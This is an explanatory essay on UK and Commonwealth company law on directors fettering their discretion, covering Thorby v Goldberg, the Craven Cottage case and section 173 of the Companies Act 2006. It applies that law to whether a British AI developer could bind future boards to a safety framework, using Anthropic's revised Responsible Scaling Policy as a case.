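# Binding a company's future directors: UK and Commonwealth law, and what it means for AI safety policy

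## Who decides in a British company, and why would anyone want to bind its future decisions?

In company law, directors fetter their discretion when they commit in advance to using one of their powers in a set way, instead of deciding when the time comes. A board does this when it promises a lender that the company will not sell its factory for ten years. Judges have long been wary of such promises because a company appoints directors to exercise judgment on its behalf, and a promise about a future decision leaves them little room to do so. But few people would deal with a company whose board could never make a lasting promise, so the law cannot simply forbid the practice.

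This old problem now matters to people who work on AI safety. Several AI developers have published policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities in their models, and some have since loosened them. Anyone who wants such a policy to last will look for a lock, meaning any legal device that makes the policy harder to weaken later. If the developer is incorporated in Britain, they must first work out who has the power to make which decisions.

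### Directors and members

The directors of a British company run it together as a board. Its members are its shareholders. A company limited by guarantee has no shares, so its members are instead the people or bodies that promise to pay a small sum if it is wound up. The articles of association, a company's main internal rules, divide power between directors and members. A company may write its own articles, but the government's default versions, in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, apply where it has not replaced them.

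Model article 3 makes the directors responsible for managing the business and lets them use all the company's powers to do it. This covers hiring a chief executive, releasing a new AI model, and adopting a policy on when not to release one. Model article 4 gives the members a reserve power to direct the directors to take or refrain from a particular step. The members exercise it by special resolution, which requires at least 75% of the votes. A direction does not undo anything the directors did before the resolution was passed. Articles 3 and 4 have the same wording in the default rules for companies limited by guarantee and for public companies.

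Members can also amend the articles by special resolution under section 21 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the main statute on British companies, although the company may have made some provisions harder to change by entrenchment. Under section 168, members can remove any director before the end of a term by ordinary resolution, which needs only a simple majority, whatever the company has agreed with the director. A service contract that guarantees five years on the board may entitle the director to compensation, but the members can still remove the director. Whoever proposes the removal must give special notice, and the vote must take place at a meeting rather than in writing, so that, as the government's Explanatory Notes to section 168 put it, the director has a right to be heard.

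Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each, and the holders of 80 of them vote in a poll at a meeting. Under sections 282 and 283 of the Act, an ordinary resolution then needs 41 votes and a special resolution needs 60. An investor who owns 51 of the 100 shares can therefore dismiss the whole board on any turnout, but cannot amend the articles if the holders of the other 49 all vote against the change. The same investor can also fill the empty seats, since model article 17 allows members to appoint directors by ordinary resolution. So a majority owner who lacks the votes to order the board to drop a policy can appoint directors who will drop it.

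### What directors owe, and to whom

Sections 171 to 177 of the *Companies Act 2006* limit how directors may use these powers by setting out seven general duties. Section 171 requires directors to follow the company's constitution, which includes its articles, and to use their powers only for the purposes for which they hold them (the proper purpose rule). Section 172 requires them to do what they honestly believe will best serve the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole, with regard to such things as long-term consequences and the effect on the community. To the extent that the company has purposes other than its members' benefit, the directors must pursue those purposes instead. Section 173 requires independent judgment, with two exceptions that are directly relevant to promises about the future. Section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence.

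The other three duties concern divided loyalty. Directors must avoid situations in which their interests conflict with the company's (section 175). They must not accept benefits that outsiders offer them because of their position (section 176). They must tell the other directors about any personal interest in a proposed company deal (section 177).

Under section 170(1), directors owe all seven duties to the company, not to the public or the users of its products. According to the Explanatory Notes on the general duties, this means that only the company can enforce the duties, although members can sometimes bring a claim on its behalf. An outsider who relied on a safety policy has no claim under these sections if the board later abandons it.

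Before 2006 the duties existed only in the decisions of judges. Under section 170(3), the general duties are based on those earlier rules and replace them. Section 170(4) requires courts to interpret the duties in the same way as the earlier rules and to have regard to them. According to the Notes, the drafters wanted the law to keep developing, which was difficult because judgments deal with particular facts while a statute has to state a rule in general words. A judge deciding today whether directors were entitled to make a promise will therefore still read cases from decades before the Act.

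### Safety frameworks, and how a board drops one

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its commitments are usually conditional. Anthropic (2026), the American developer of the Claude models, describes its original framework of September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks of this kind.

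In a British company with the default articles, a framework is an ordinary board policy. The directors adopt it under their general power to manage the business and can repeal it under the same power. Any director may call a board meeting by giving the others notice of the time and place, and model article 9 sets no minimum notice period. Two directors make a quorum unless the board has fixed a higher number. A majority of those voting decides the matter, and the chair has a casting vote in a tie. Five directors could therefore adopt a framework unanimously in January and repeal it in February by three votes to two.

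The directors might try to limit their own power to change the policy. They could delegate decisions about it to a safety committee, but model article 5 lets them revoke any delegation. They could also make a rule that only a unanimous board may amend the policy. Model article 16 lets a board make rules about how it takes decisions, but those rules are subject to the articles, and article 7 already provides for majority decisions. Even if the unanimity rule were valid, the directors who made it could presumably repeal it. The directors' general duties add little protection because, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006), it is for the directors, not the courts, to judge in good faith what will promote the company's success. Directors who sincerely believe a looser policy will serve the company better are therefore unlikely to breach those duties by adopting one.

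Anthropic has loosened a public safety commitment, though under American law. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, records that the early versions included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced these commitments with a set of plans for itself and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

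No one had to break a rule to make that change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might, but that readers could easily take it for a case of "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up. The same document requires the Trust's approval for the choice of outside reviewers, but not for changes to the policy.

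### Whether binding is wise

Anthropic's reasons for the change are also reasons to hesitate before making any commitment permanent. One is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic did keep a commitment to delay development where it has a clear lead or where its competitors have strong safeguards. Another reason is that the thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic reports that its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. A company that had permanently fixed its 2023 thresholds would have had to accept that ambiguity or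 go to court to resolve it.

The argument for binding future directors is that a safety commitment is easy to keep until a dangerous capability appears and a competitor is close behind, which is when the people who made it have the most reason to reconsider. Competition of this kind was foreseeable in 2023. If a developer can withdraw its promise as soon as the promise becomes hard to keep, governments and rival developers have less reason to rely on it, and rivals have less reason to match it. The problem affects more than one company. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review which found that the leading developers had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

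Both arguments have force, and together they make a lock harder to design than it first looks. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of the revisions added oversight, but others are hard to classify. The July 2026 version, for example, cut the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, on the ground that some of the material was too sensitive to circulate so widely. Readers could see that change as better security or as less scrutiny. A useful lock has to let a company correct its policy without letting it remove the policy's substance, and someone needs the authority to decide which of these a revision does.

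### Whom a lock has to hold against

Three different parties might want to weaken a safety policy at a British developer, and each would use a different power.

A majority of the directors who adopted the policy may later want to abandon it, perhaps because money is short or a rival has released something better. For the reasons already given, their own earlier resolution will not stop them. An obligation that they cannot cancel alone might, such as a contract with an outsider who is willing to sue, or a rule in the articles, which section 171 requires them to obey and which they have no power to amend.

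A new board poses another difficulty, because its members never promised anything. Directors retire and resign, so an entire board can change within a few years without anyone intending to attack the policy. A personal undertaking by the old directors does not bind their successors. The company is a separate legal person that stays the same when its directors change, so a promise meant to outlast the board has to be made by the company.

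The owners are the most powerful of the three. "Owners" here means the company's members, including the guarantors of a company without shares, who have the same kinds of vote although they don't own the company in the ordinary sense. A bare majority of the votes is enough to replace the directors, and 75% is enough to direct the board to abandon the policy or to delete an ordinary article that protects it. A parent company that holds every share can pass either kind of resolution alone, so even a rule in the articles that the directors could not override, however many of them agreed, lasts only until the parent decides to remove it.

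In a young company, the directors and the members may be the same few people. Founders often sit on the board and hold most of the members' votes, so a lock that relies on either group to restrain the other cannot stop the founders if they change their minds. It can work only if someone else holds a vote or a contractual right that the founders cannot take away.

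## When may directors promise in advance how they will use their powers?

An outsider can use a contractual right to restrain a board only if the directors were free to grant that right. Courts in Australia and England have accepted that directors may grant such rights in ordinary commercial contracts. They rejected the traditional objection that directors cannot promise in advance how they will use their powers (known as fettering) because those powers are fiduciary, meaning that directors must use them for the company's benefit rather than their own. Under that objection, a contract obliging a board to keep its safety policy would be void. But the courts' reasoning supports some promises about AI safety much better than others.

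### The time of decision

The main answer to the objection comes from *Thorby v Goldberg*, decided in 1964 by Australia's highest court, the High Court. All the shareholders of a company had made an agreement that could work only if the board took certain steps, and the directors had promised that the board would take them. In the lawsuit that followed, the defendants argued that the agreement was illegal and void because it restricted in advance how the directors could use their powers.

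Justice Kitto replied that in many transactions, such as a sale of land, the proper time for directors to use their discretion is when they negotiate the contract, not when they perform it. Suppose a board agrees in March to sell a warehouse and hand it over in June. The directors decide in March whether the sale is good for the company, and in June they only have to sign the transfer. Even if the warehouse has doubled in value by then, they cannot refuse to complete on the ground that their duty now requires them to get the June price. Kitto saw no reason to treat the agreement before him differently. If the directors honestly believed, when they entered into it, that making it and carrying it out would serve the company's interests, they could bind themselves to do what it required of the board.

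Justice Owen also reasoned that if the directors had properly considered the agreement before signing and had concluded that it was best for the company, they had already exercised their discretion, so it made no sense to accuse them of fettering it. The court was ruling on the written pleadings, and the defendants had not alleged that the directors neglected to consider the matter properly, so their defence failed.

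This argument holds only if the directors really did decide the matter when they signed. That is true of a board that approves the sale of one warehouse, but not of a board that promises to follow a partner's instructions on every future sale, because it has not considered any of those sales. Kitto spoke of "many kinds of transactions", which implies that there are others, but he did not say how to tell them apart.

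He also described a situation in which all the shareholders wanted the deal. Justice Menzies relied on that fact directly, reasoning that the directors had promised only what all the shareholders had committed themselves to bring about. So *Thorby* can be read as a case about directors deciding early or about owners agreeing unanimously. An English court had to choose between those readings 28 years later.

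### Craven Cottage

The dispute in *Fulham Football Club Ltd and others v Cabra Estates plc* (full judgment in Estates Gazette) concerned Craven Cottage, the club's home ground in west London. Vicenza Developments, a subsidiary of the developer Cabra Estates, owned the freehold, and the company behind the football club held the lease through a subsidiary of its own. In February 1989 Vicenza applied for planning permission to cover the whole site with housing, which would have forced the club to share another team's ground. The local council responded with a smaller scheme that kept the pitch, and in May it made a compulsory purchase order for the site. The government called a public inquiry into both plans, starting on 30 January 1990.

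The football company and its directors supported the council until about 27 January, but changed sides on 28 January. Vicenza promised the football company, in a written agreement, £2 million immediately and a further £9 million or more if it obtained planning permission and vacant possession of the ground. Cabra guaranteed Vicenza's obligations.

On the same day, the football company's four directors and a corporate shareholder, Ruxley Holdings, signed a separate letter of undertaking to Cabra. Together they held all the company's shares. They promised to use their powers "as directors and members" to make the football company withdraw its support for the compulsory purchase. The company would supply no witnesses or documents to help the council, and would not object to Vicenza's current planning applications or to any other application to redevelop the ground. It would also write to the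 authorities in support of Vicenza's applications whenever Cabra asked. These obligations were to last seven years, or until Vicenza obtained permission for a major development if that came sooner.

The directors kept their word at the first inquiry, but in November 1990 the government rejected both schemes. Vicenza submitted new applications, the council refused them, and a second inquiry opened on 2 June 1992. When Vicenza's solicitors asked for a letter of support, the directors declined. Their solicitors explained on 5 June that the undertakings had been meant to give the club financial security, which Cabra's own financial position had since undermined. They added that the directors' "fiduciary duty qualifies any contractual obligations" that might still apply. Three days later the football company, its directors and Ruxley asked the High Court to declare that they could give the inquiry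 whatever relevant evidence they thought was in the club's best interests.

Mr Justice Chadwick heard the case within days and found for them on two grounds. He read the undertaking as covering only the 1989 compulsory purchase order and any replacement for it, so it did not cover Vicenza's new applications. He also held that a contract under which someone could be sued for giving honest evidence to a public inquiry was contrary to public policy. But he rejected the argument about directors' duties because, in his view, a promise by directors could not be an improper fetter when the people who made it were the company's only members, or when all the members had approved it.

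The Court of Appeal reversed his decision on 31 July 1992, according to The Independent's *Agreement not to oppose planning appeal lawful*. Lord Justice Neill gave the judgment, sitting with Lords Justices Balcombe and Steyn. The judges read the letter together with the main agreement because the parties had used two documents only for tax reasons. The main agreement required Vicenza to keep the football company informed of future planning applications, which showed that both sides had expected further applications. Everyone accepted that the duty to write letters of support covered later applications, and the judges thought it would be strange if the duty not to object were narrower.

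On public policy, the court found that promises to support a buyer's or developer's planning applications were common in land deals. A standard collection of legal forms had included them since at least 1969. No contract could require a witness to lie or to ignore a court summons to testify, but the directors wanted to volunteer their opposition after the company had taken a large payment for their support. The court also saw no objection to the company stating in its letter of support that it was writing because of the undertaking.

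### Why their duty did not release the directors

The judges accepted that directors must act in good faith in the interests of their company, but said that directors may still sometimes bind themselves by contract to use their powers in a particular way. A complete ban could stop companies from making contracts that benefit them. In the Craven Cottage deal, for example, Cabra wanted the football company's support at future inquiries. It would have had little reason to pay for that support if the directors could withdraw it whenever they thought doing so would be better for the company.

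The court then adopted what it called the "true rule" from *Thorby v Goldberg*. If directors negotiating a contract honestly think that entering into the transaction and carrying it out is in the interests of the company as a whole, they may bind themselves to do whatever is necessary to put it into effect. The judges took this wording from the headnote, the law reporter's summary at the top of a published case. The headnote does not mention unanimous shareholders, although Kitto's own reasoning did.

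The judges applied the rule to everything the parties had agreed on 28 January 1990. Taken alone, the letter of undertaking was a burden, since it obliged the directors to support a developer who wanted to move the club out of its home. But it was part of a set of arrangements that brought the company substantial benefits, so the directors had not improperly fettered their discretion, even though by 1992 they thought the bargain had turned out badly.

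As a fallback, the football company's side argued that the undertaking contained an unwritten term excusing the directors from anything inconsistent with their duties to the company. The court refused to imply one, which follows from the argument about timing. If the directors had properly used their discretion in January 1990, keeping the promise in 1992 was not a breach of duty, so there was nothing to excuse. The term would also have made the promise nearly worthless to Cabra, since the directors could have invoked it whenever they honestly changed their minds.

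The judges declined to rest their decision on Chadwick's simpler point that every member had agreed, because "the company is more than just the sum total of its members". Directors owe their duties to the company, they reasoned, and its present and future creditors also have an interest in how it is run. The Companies Act then in force also required directors to have regard to the interests of employees.

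A board therefore does not need the consent of every shareholder to make a binding promise, so a company with thousands of investors can rely on the rule just as one with five can. But founders who own all the shares cannot assume that their agreement will make a promise binding if it was bad for the company. All the shareholders had agreed in both *Thorby* and *Fulham*, however, so neither court had to enforce a promise that some shareholders had opposed from the start.

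### Promises about what shareholders will do

Two earlier English decisions seemed to support the opposite view. The company had agreed to a purchase in *Rackham v Peek Foods* and to a sale in *John Crowther v Carpets International*. Each deal needed shareholder approval, and the directors had promised to use their best endeavours to obtain it. Before the vote, the directors turned against the deal, in *Rackham* because the purchase now looked bad and in *Crowther* because a rival had offered more. In both cases the judge held the promise unenforceable.

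The Court of Appeal noted that nobody had cited *Thorby* in either case. It said that the two decisions might be right on their particular facts, but would be wrong if they meant that directors can never bind themselves. It did not say which facts might justify them.

The most likely explanation is that the directors had promised to influence a decision that belonged to someone else. Shareholders who vote on a deal rely on the board for honest advice. A director who keeps an earlier promise to recommend a deal that he or she now thinks is bad misleads them. In *Fulham* no such vote was pending, and the promise concerned what the company would do at a planning inquiry. Promises to recommend a takeover bid raise the same difficulty. *The Validity of Deal Protection Devices in Negotiated Acquisition or Merger Transactions* (Wan, 2010) describes them as subject to an implied term in British law,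 under which the promise lapses once a better offer has arrived and the directors can no longer honestly recommend the first one. The Court of Appeal refused to read a very similar exception into the Craven Cottage undertaking, and the directors' role as advisers probably explains the difference.

When the company itself makes a promise, the law also distinguishes between the board and the members. In *Northern Counties Securities, Ltd v Jackson & Steeple, Ltd* (1974, on Trans-Lex), a company had promised a court to use its best endeavours to have some shares quoted on the Stock Exchange. When it took no effective steps to issue the shares, the other party brought the directors into the proceedings, but the shareholders remained free to vote as they pleased. A safety promise about the board's own conduct, such as running a test before releasing a model, therefore has firmer support than a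 promise that the board will persuade the members to keep a safety rule in the articles.

Regulation has since superseded much of this case law on takeovers. Until 2011, bidders commonly asked target companies to agree to exclusive negotiations or to pay a fee if the deal collapsed. According to an article on Mondaq, the Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, tightened its rules in September 2011 after the controversy over Kraft's bid for Cadbury. According to Westhead's *Takeover Panel Practice Statement No 27*, the Panel's executive treats several promises by a target's directors to a bidder as breaches of the rules, including promises to recommend the offer, to vote for board resolutions needed to carry it out, and to run the business in a particular way while the offer is open. A bidder for a British AI developer covered by the rules therefore probably could not make the developer's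 directors promise to maintain a particular testing programme during the bid.

### How far the rule reaches

Outside takeovers, the rule depends first on what the directors believed when they signed. The Craven Cottage directors had switched sides within about a day, which might have raised doubts about how carefully they had considered their promise. But they were the ones trying to escape it, and they could hardly argue that they had made it dishonestly or without thinking. A safety contract might be challenged by someone who hadn't made the promise, such as a new board or an investor who had opposed the contract from the start. Minutes recording why the directors thought the contract would help the company, and what they expected it to cost, would then be valuable evidence.

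Honest belief may not be enough if the directors used their powers for the wrong purpose. Wan notes that English courts treat a board's decision as a breach of duty if its main purpose is to frustrate an unwelcome takeover bid, although some judges have suggested that they would not interfere if the directors honestly thought the decision was in the company's interests. A board that signed a twenty-year safety contract mainly to deter a particular buyer would risk breaching its duty, even if it also cared about safety.

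The judgment is less clear about how much the company must gain. The rule from the headnote requires only that the directors honestly think the transaction is in the company's interests. But the judges also spoke of a contract "manifestly for the benefit of the company", and they based their conclusion on the substantial benefits the company had received. They did not have to decide whether an honest but mistaken belief would be enough, because £2 million was clearly a real benefit. Part of the benefit could also be uncertain. Most of the money depended on a planning permission that Vicenza had still not obtained when the case reached court.

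A promise must also be clear enough for a court to apply. One clause of the undertaking required the football company to make a "reciprocal response" if any director or employee departed from the agreed position. For example, if one of them gave evidence against Vicenza, the company would have to send a witness to contradict it. On appeal, Cabra's own barrister conceded that this clause was too vague and uncertain to enforce. The judges added that it could have put a witness in an impossible position if someone asked about the directors' recent discussions.

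Kitto observed in *Thorby* that an agreement is not void for uncertainty merely because it leaves one side a choice about how to carry out its promise. A developer could therefore promise that an outside laboratory will test each new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and leave itself free to choose the laboratory. But a promise to "take safety seriously" would be too vague for a judge to enforce.

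A promise to use best endeavours falls between the two. The trade magazine Building describes *Terrell v Mabie Todd* (1952), in which a company had promised its best endeavours to sell fountain pens that used the claimant's invention. The court held that the directors did not have to keep making and selling the pens to the certain ruin of the company, or in complete disregard of its shareholders' interests. If a developer promised its best endeavours to keep dangerous models off the market, its directors could make a similar argument when a delay threatened the company's survival, which is probably when the people who wanted the promise would most need it.

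### A safety promise that brings in no money

A safety framework on a company's website differs from the promises in these cases. English law normally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return or if the promise is in a deed, a formal document that is binding even if nothing is given in return. A web page will usually meet neither condition. The Craven Cottage undertaking met both, because it was part of a paid transaction and was under seal, which was then the way to make a deed.

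Suppose a British developer instead signs a deed with a safety charity, promising never to release a model above a stated level of capability without the charity's consent. The charity pays nothing, but that does not prevent it from suing, because the promise is in a deed. The directors or their successors could still argue that the promise was an improper fetter, and neither *Thorby* nor *Fulham* settles whether they would be right.

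The charity would have a reasonable case. The headnote rule does not mention money, and directors might honestly believe that the promise will attract customers and staff or reassure regulators. The Court of Appeal also did not require directors to foresee every decision they commit themselves to. The Craven Cottage directors promised that for up to seven years they would support planning applications that nobody had yet drafted. The charity could add that an if-then commitment resembles the sale of the warehouse, because the board decides at the outset what will happen if a model crosses the threshold and later only has to act on the result.

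But the objections seem stronger. The rule allows directors to bind themselves to do what is necessary to carry out a transaction, but the charity's deed contains no transaction apart from the restriction itself. The court's practical reason for the rule was that companies would otherwise lose beneficial contracts, which has less force when the other side provides nothing. The argument about timing also weakens as the promise gets longer and its subject less predictable. Seven years of planning applications for one football ground is a limited commitment, whereas a promise with no end date about technology that does not yet exist covers decisions the directors could not have considered when they signed. Thresholds that looked clear in 2023 also turned out to need a good deal of judgment, which undermines the comparison with a board that only has to sign the transfer.

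A promise made in a paid contract would be much more likely to be valid. Suppose a group of hospitals agrees to pay the same developer £50 million over five years to use its models, and in return the developer promises to have a named laboratory test every new model before release in those five years. The hospitals have an obvious reason to want the tests, just as a property developer buying land wants the seller's support for its planning applications. The promise has a fixed term and a clear subject, and the company is paid for it. If the board decided in the third year that the tests were a costly mistake, it would find little in *Fulham* to support an argument that the promise had never been valid, though it might have other ways out.

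A court would be more likely to uphold the charity's deed if the charity funded some of the company's safety research in exchange for the promise, and replaced the permanent veto with specified tests over a fixed period. However, the company would be free of the deed when that period ended.

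## What does section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 allow?

*Thorby* and *Fulham* are case law, but since October 2007 British courts have had to start from section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006*. It requires a director to exercise independent judgment. A director does not breach this duty by acting "in accordance with an agreement duly entered into by the company" that limits how its directors may use their discretion in future, or by acting "in a way authorised by the company's constitution".

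These exceptions protect directors who keep a promise, but do not require them to keep it. For example, if the developer has promised a group of hospitals that a named laboratory will test every new model, a director who thinks the tests are a waste of money does not breach section 173 by voting to pay for them because of the contract. If the board refused to pay, the hospitals would have to sue the company for breach of contract, because section 173 gives them no claim.

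### A director's own judgment

According to the government's Explanatory Notes on section 173, the duty restates an existing principle that directors must use their powers "without subordinating their powers to the will of others". They can still listen to others. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Directors general duties under the Companies Act 2006* (2022), guidance from a professional body for company secretaries, encourages directors to take professional advice when they need it, as long as they rely on it only to a reasonable extent and make the final judgment themselves. A board can therefore read a laboratory's report on a new model and do what the laboratory recommends. But directors who release a model only because a large customer told them to are probably in breach.

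The duty is most awkward for nominee directors, who owe their seats to a particular shareholder or other outsider. The Institute tells directors linked to a major shareholder to set aside any representative role and decide each question on its merits. Similarly, it says that a director who represents a family in its business may consult the family but must make clear that the final decision is the director's own. A director of a subsidiary may consider what the parent company wants, as long as the decision is in the subsidiary's interests.

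Suppose a safety charity has the right to appoint one of an AI developer's five directors. The charity's nominee can raise its concerns at every meeting and may well find them persuasive. But unless one of the exceptions applies, the nominee cannot promise to vote against every release the charity opposes. The same rule prevents an investor's nominee from promising to vote for every release.

The Notes explain that section 173 also lets directors delegate decisions if the company's constitution gives them the power to do so, though the section does not itself give them that power. The default articles do, so a board could let a safety committee or an outside laboratory decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Institute warns that directors who delegate should not give up all responsibility.

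### An agreement made by the company

The exception for agreements grew out of the rule in *Thorby*, but its wording differs from that rule and from an earlier proposal to state it in plain words. *Company Directors* (1999), a report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the two official law reform bodies, made that proposal in a draft statement of directors' duties. The draft allowed a director to agree to act in a particular way to bring about a transaction if the director believed in good faith that the transaction was in the company's interests. Section 173 does not mention good faith or a transaction, and it requires the company, rather than the director, to have made the agreement.

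The word "duly" may partly make up for the missing reference to good faith. The Act does not define it, but at the least, someone with authority must have made the agreement for the company, and the company must have followed any necessary formalities. For example, a deed made without a company seal needs the signatures of two directors, of a director and the company secretary, or of one director in front of a witness. A court might also hold that a company has not "duly" entered into an agreement if its directors approved it dishonestly. That would make little difference to those directors, because section 172 already requires them to act in good faith. It could matter more to a later director who honoured the agreement without knowing how it came about.

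The missing reference to a transaction matters more for safety promises. One objection to the deed that a developer gave a charity for nothing in return was that the deed contained no transaction apart from the restriction itself. Section 173 weakens that objection because it requires only an agreement that restricts the directors' discretion, so the restriction could be the agreement's whole purpose. If the company signed the deed, a director who complied with it would have a good argument that the exception applied.

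It is hard to read section 173 as requiring a wider bargain, because it does not mention one. Someone challenging the deed could reply that section 170(4) requires courts to interpret the duties in the light of the older cases, and that *Thorby* and *Fulham* both involved a wider bargain. The stronger objection now is that the company gets too little from the deed, which is a matter for section 172.

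### When the directors sign and the company does not

Read literally, section 173 would not cover directors who kept a promise like the one in *Fulham* today, because it requires the company itself to have made the agreement. The football company's four directors and its corporate shareholder signed the letter of undertaking to Cabra, but the company was a party only to the main agreement with Vicenza.

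Before the Act, directors could make such a promise themselves. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Company Directors* (1998), the consultation paper that preceded the 1999 report, explained that directors who decided a contract was in the company's best interests could "themselves enter into any undertaking" about their powers that was necessary to carry it out. The paper cited *Fulham* and *Thorby* for this. The 1999 draft also allowed the director to make the promise.

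There are good reasons to think the Act narrowed the rule. Its words are clear, and under section 170(3) the statutory duties replace the old ones. According to the Explanatory Notes, directors must not fetter their discretion unless one of the two exceptions applies, which leaves no obvious room for a third. The law firm CMS, writing about the Bill that became the Act, thought older cases were likely to have less authority if they had stated a duty differently. Jonathan Djanogly, an opposition MP, complained during the debates that Parliament was replacing a flexible system with an inflexible one.

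A narrower rule that treated directors' personal promises differently from the company's would also make some sense. An outsider can sue directors personally for breaking a promise they made in their own names, so the directors have a private reason to keep it even when doing so harms the company. They have less at stake personally when the promise binds only the company.

However, the government does not seem to have intended a change. *Company Law Reform* (2005), the Department of Trade and Industry policy paper that preceded the Bill, said the new statement of duties would change the rules on directors who want to pursue business opportunities for themselves, but it announced no change to the rule on independence. It also said courts would have room to interpret and develop the duties. The Explanatory Notes describe section 173 as codifying the current law, and section 170(4) directs judges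 to the earlier cases.

In the first judicial comment on the neighbouring duties in sections 171 and 172, the Scottish judge Lord Glennie said that they seemed to "do little more than set out the pre-existing law". The article *An Accidental Change to Directors’ Duties?* questioned whether that was true. Section 173 may also have changed the law by accident, since a drafter who meant only to summarise *Fulham* could have left out the feature that made the case unusual.

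A court that wanted to preserve the result in *Fulham* could treat the letter and the main agreement as a single arrangement, as the Court of Appeal did in 1992. The football company was a party to that arrangement, so it had arguably entered into an agreement that restricted its directors. A court could also rely on Justice Kitto's point about timing and hold that directors who thought carefully before making a promise need no exception when they keep it. But that argument would make the exception for agreements almost unnecessary, and courts usually assume that Parliament included words for a reason.

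Treating the documents as one arrangement therefore seems the better solution, and little of the old rule would be lost. *Thorby* gave directors no general freedom to make personal promises about their powers when there was no company contract to carry out. If three founders who sit on a developer's board write to a charity promising never to vote for a weaker safety framework, and the company has no contract with the charity, they would have struggled to defend that promise under the old law too.

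Lawyers can avoid the puzzle by making the company a party to the promise. The same precaution is sensible for a shareholders' agreement, which is a contract among shareholders, separate from the articles. *The Companies Act 2006 and key changes to the duties of directors*, a 2008 commentary, describes section 173 as allowing directors to follow a shareholder agreement "properly entered into". Directors can safely rely on the exception for agreements, however, only if the company has also signed the shareholders' agreement.

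### Why a policy is not an agreement

An agreement needs at least two parties, and a board resolution involves only one. If a board resolves to adopt a safety framework, the company has not agreed anything with anyone. However, the Chartered Governance Institute says in its guidance that the circumstances covered by the exception for agreements "include a previous collective board decision". This is difficult to reconcile with the wording of the Act. The guidance is easier to defend if it refers to a board's decision to approve a contract.

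A framework on a company's website normally has no counterparty, although a public statement can occasionally become a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), a manufacturer had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza, and the Court of Appeal made it pay a customer who did. An AI developer could similarly offer to pay anyone who proved that it had released an untested model. But in most frameworks, companies do not ask readers to do anything in return, and they generally expect to revise the frameworks.

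A voluntary pledge to a government comes closer, because it has an identifiable recipient. But the government usually gives nothing in return, the company does not sign a deed, and the word "voluntary" suggests that neither side expects to enforce it in court. The Act refers to an "agreement", not a "contract", so a company might argue that a document can qualify without being legally enforceable. But the agreement must also restrict the directors' discretion, and a pledge that the company can abandon whenever it likes hardly does that.

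The same pledge could qualify if the parties put it into a binding document. Suppose the government gives a developer £10 million of computing time, and in return the company promises in writing that for three years it will test every new model. The company now has a counterparty and has received something for its promise, and the promise clearly limits what the board can do. If the government gave nothing, the company could make the promise by deed instead. It would be wise to have the government sign the deed too, because a deed that only the company signs can be binding, but a court might be less willing to call it an agreement.

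Section 173 does not prevent a company from having an ordinary safety framework. Directors who follow a policy because they still think it is right are exercising their own judgment each time. But a director may come to think the policy is a mistake and vote to keep it only because an earlier board adopted it. That director cannot rely on the exception for agreements, and may have a duty to vote for a change.

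### What the constitution can authorise

Directors who have no agreement to rely on may still be able to rely on the company's constitution. Under section 17, this includes the articles and the resolutions and agreements listed in section 29. That list covers every special resolution, and any unanimous agreement among the members that does what would otherwise have required one. If members with 75% of the votes direct the board to keep its safety framework for three years, the constitution authorises the directors to comply, and section 171 requires them to do so while the direction stands.

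For the purposes of directors' duties, section 257 widens the definition again to include any resolution or other decision made in accordance with the constitution, and any decision by the members that the law treats as a decision of the company. Courts have long accepted that informal agreement among all the members can sometimes have the same effect as a vote at a meeting.

This suggests another way to reach the *Fulham* result under the Act. Since the people who signed the letter of undertaking held all the football company's shares, a court could treat the letter as a unanimous decision of the members that authorised the directors to support Cabra's plans. Unanimity did not satisfy the Court of Appeal in 1992, but under the Act it might answer the complaint about independence. The directors would still have to meet their duty under section 172, and this route would not help a company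 whose shareholders were divided.

Section 257 may also support the Institute's view about board decisions better than the exception for agreements does. Read literally, "any resolution or other decision" could include a board resolution passed under the articles. A director who followed a properly adopted framework would then be acting in a way that the constitution authorised. A court might resist that reading, since it would let directors excuse themselves from exercising independent judgment just by passing a resolution. Even if the reading is correct, it does not make a framework harder to repeal.

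The articles offer more scope. The Institute explains that they can make directors' duties stricter, but can dilute them only where the Act allows it, as it does in section 173. A developer's articles could therefore authorise the charity's nominee to follow the charity's instructions on whether to release a model. They could also require the whole board to accept an outside laboratory's finding that a model is too dangerous to release. Without such an article, a director who automatically deferred to the charity or the laboratory would risk breaching the duty.

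### The duties that still apply at signing

The exceptions in section 173 apply only to the duty to exercise independent judgment. Under section 179, more than one of the general duties may apply to the same conduct, so directors who approve an agreement must also comply with the others.

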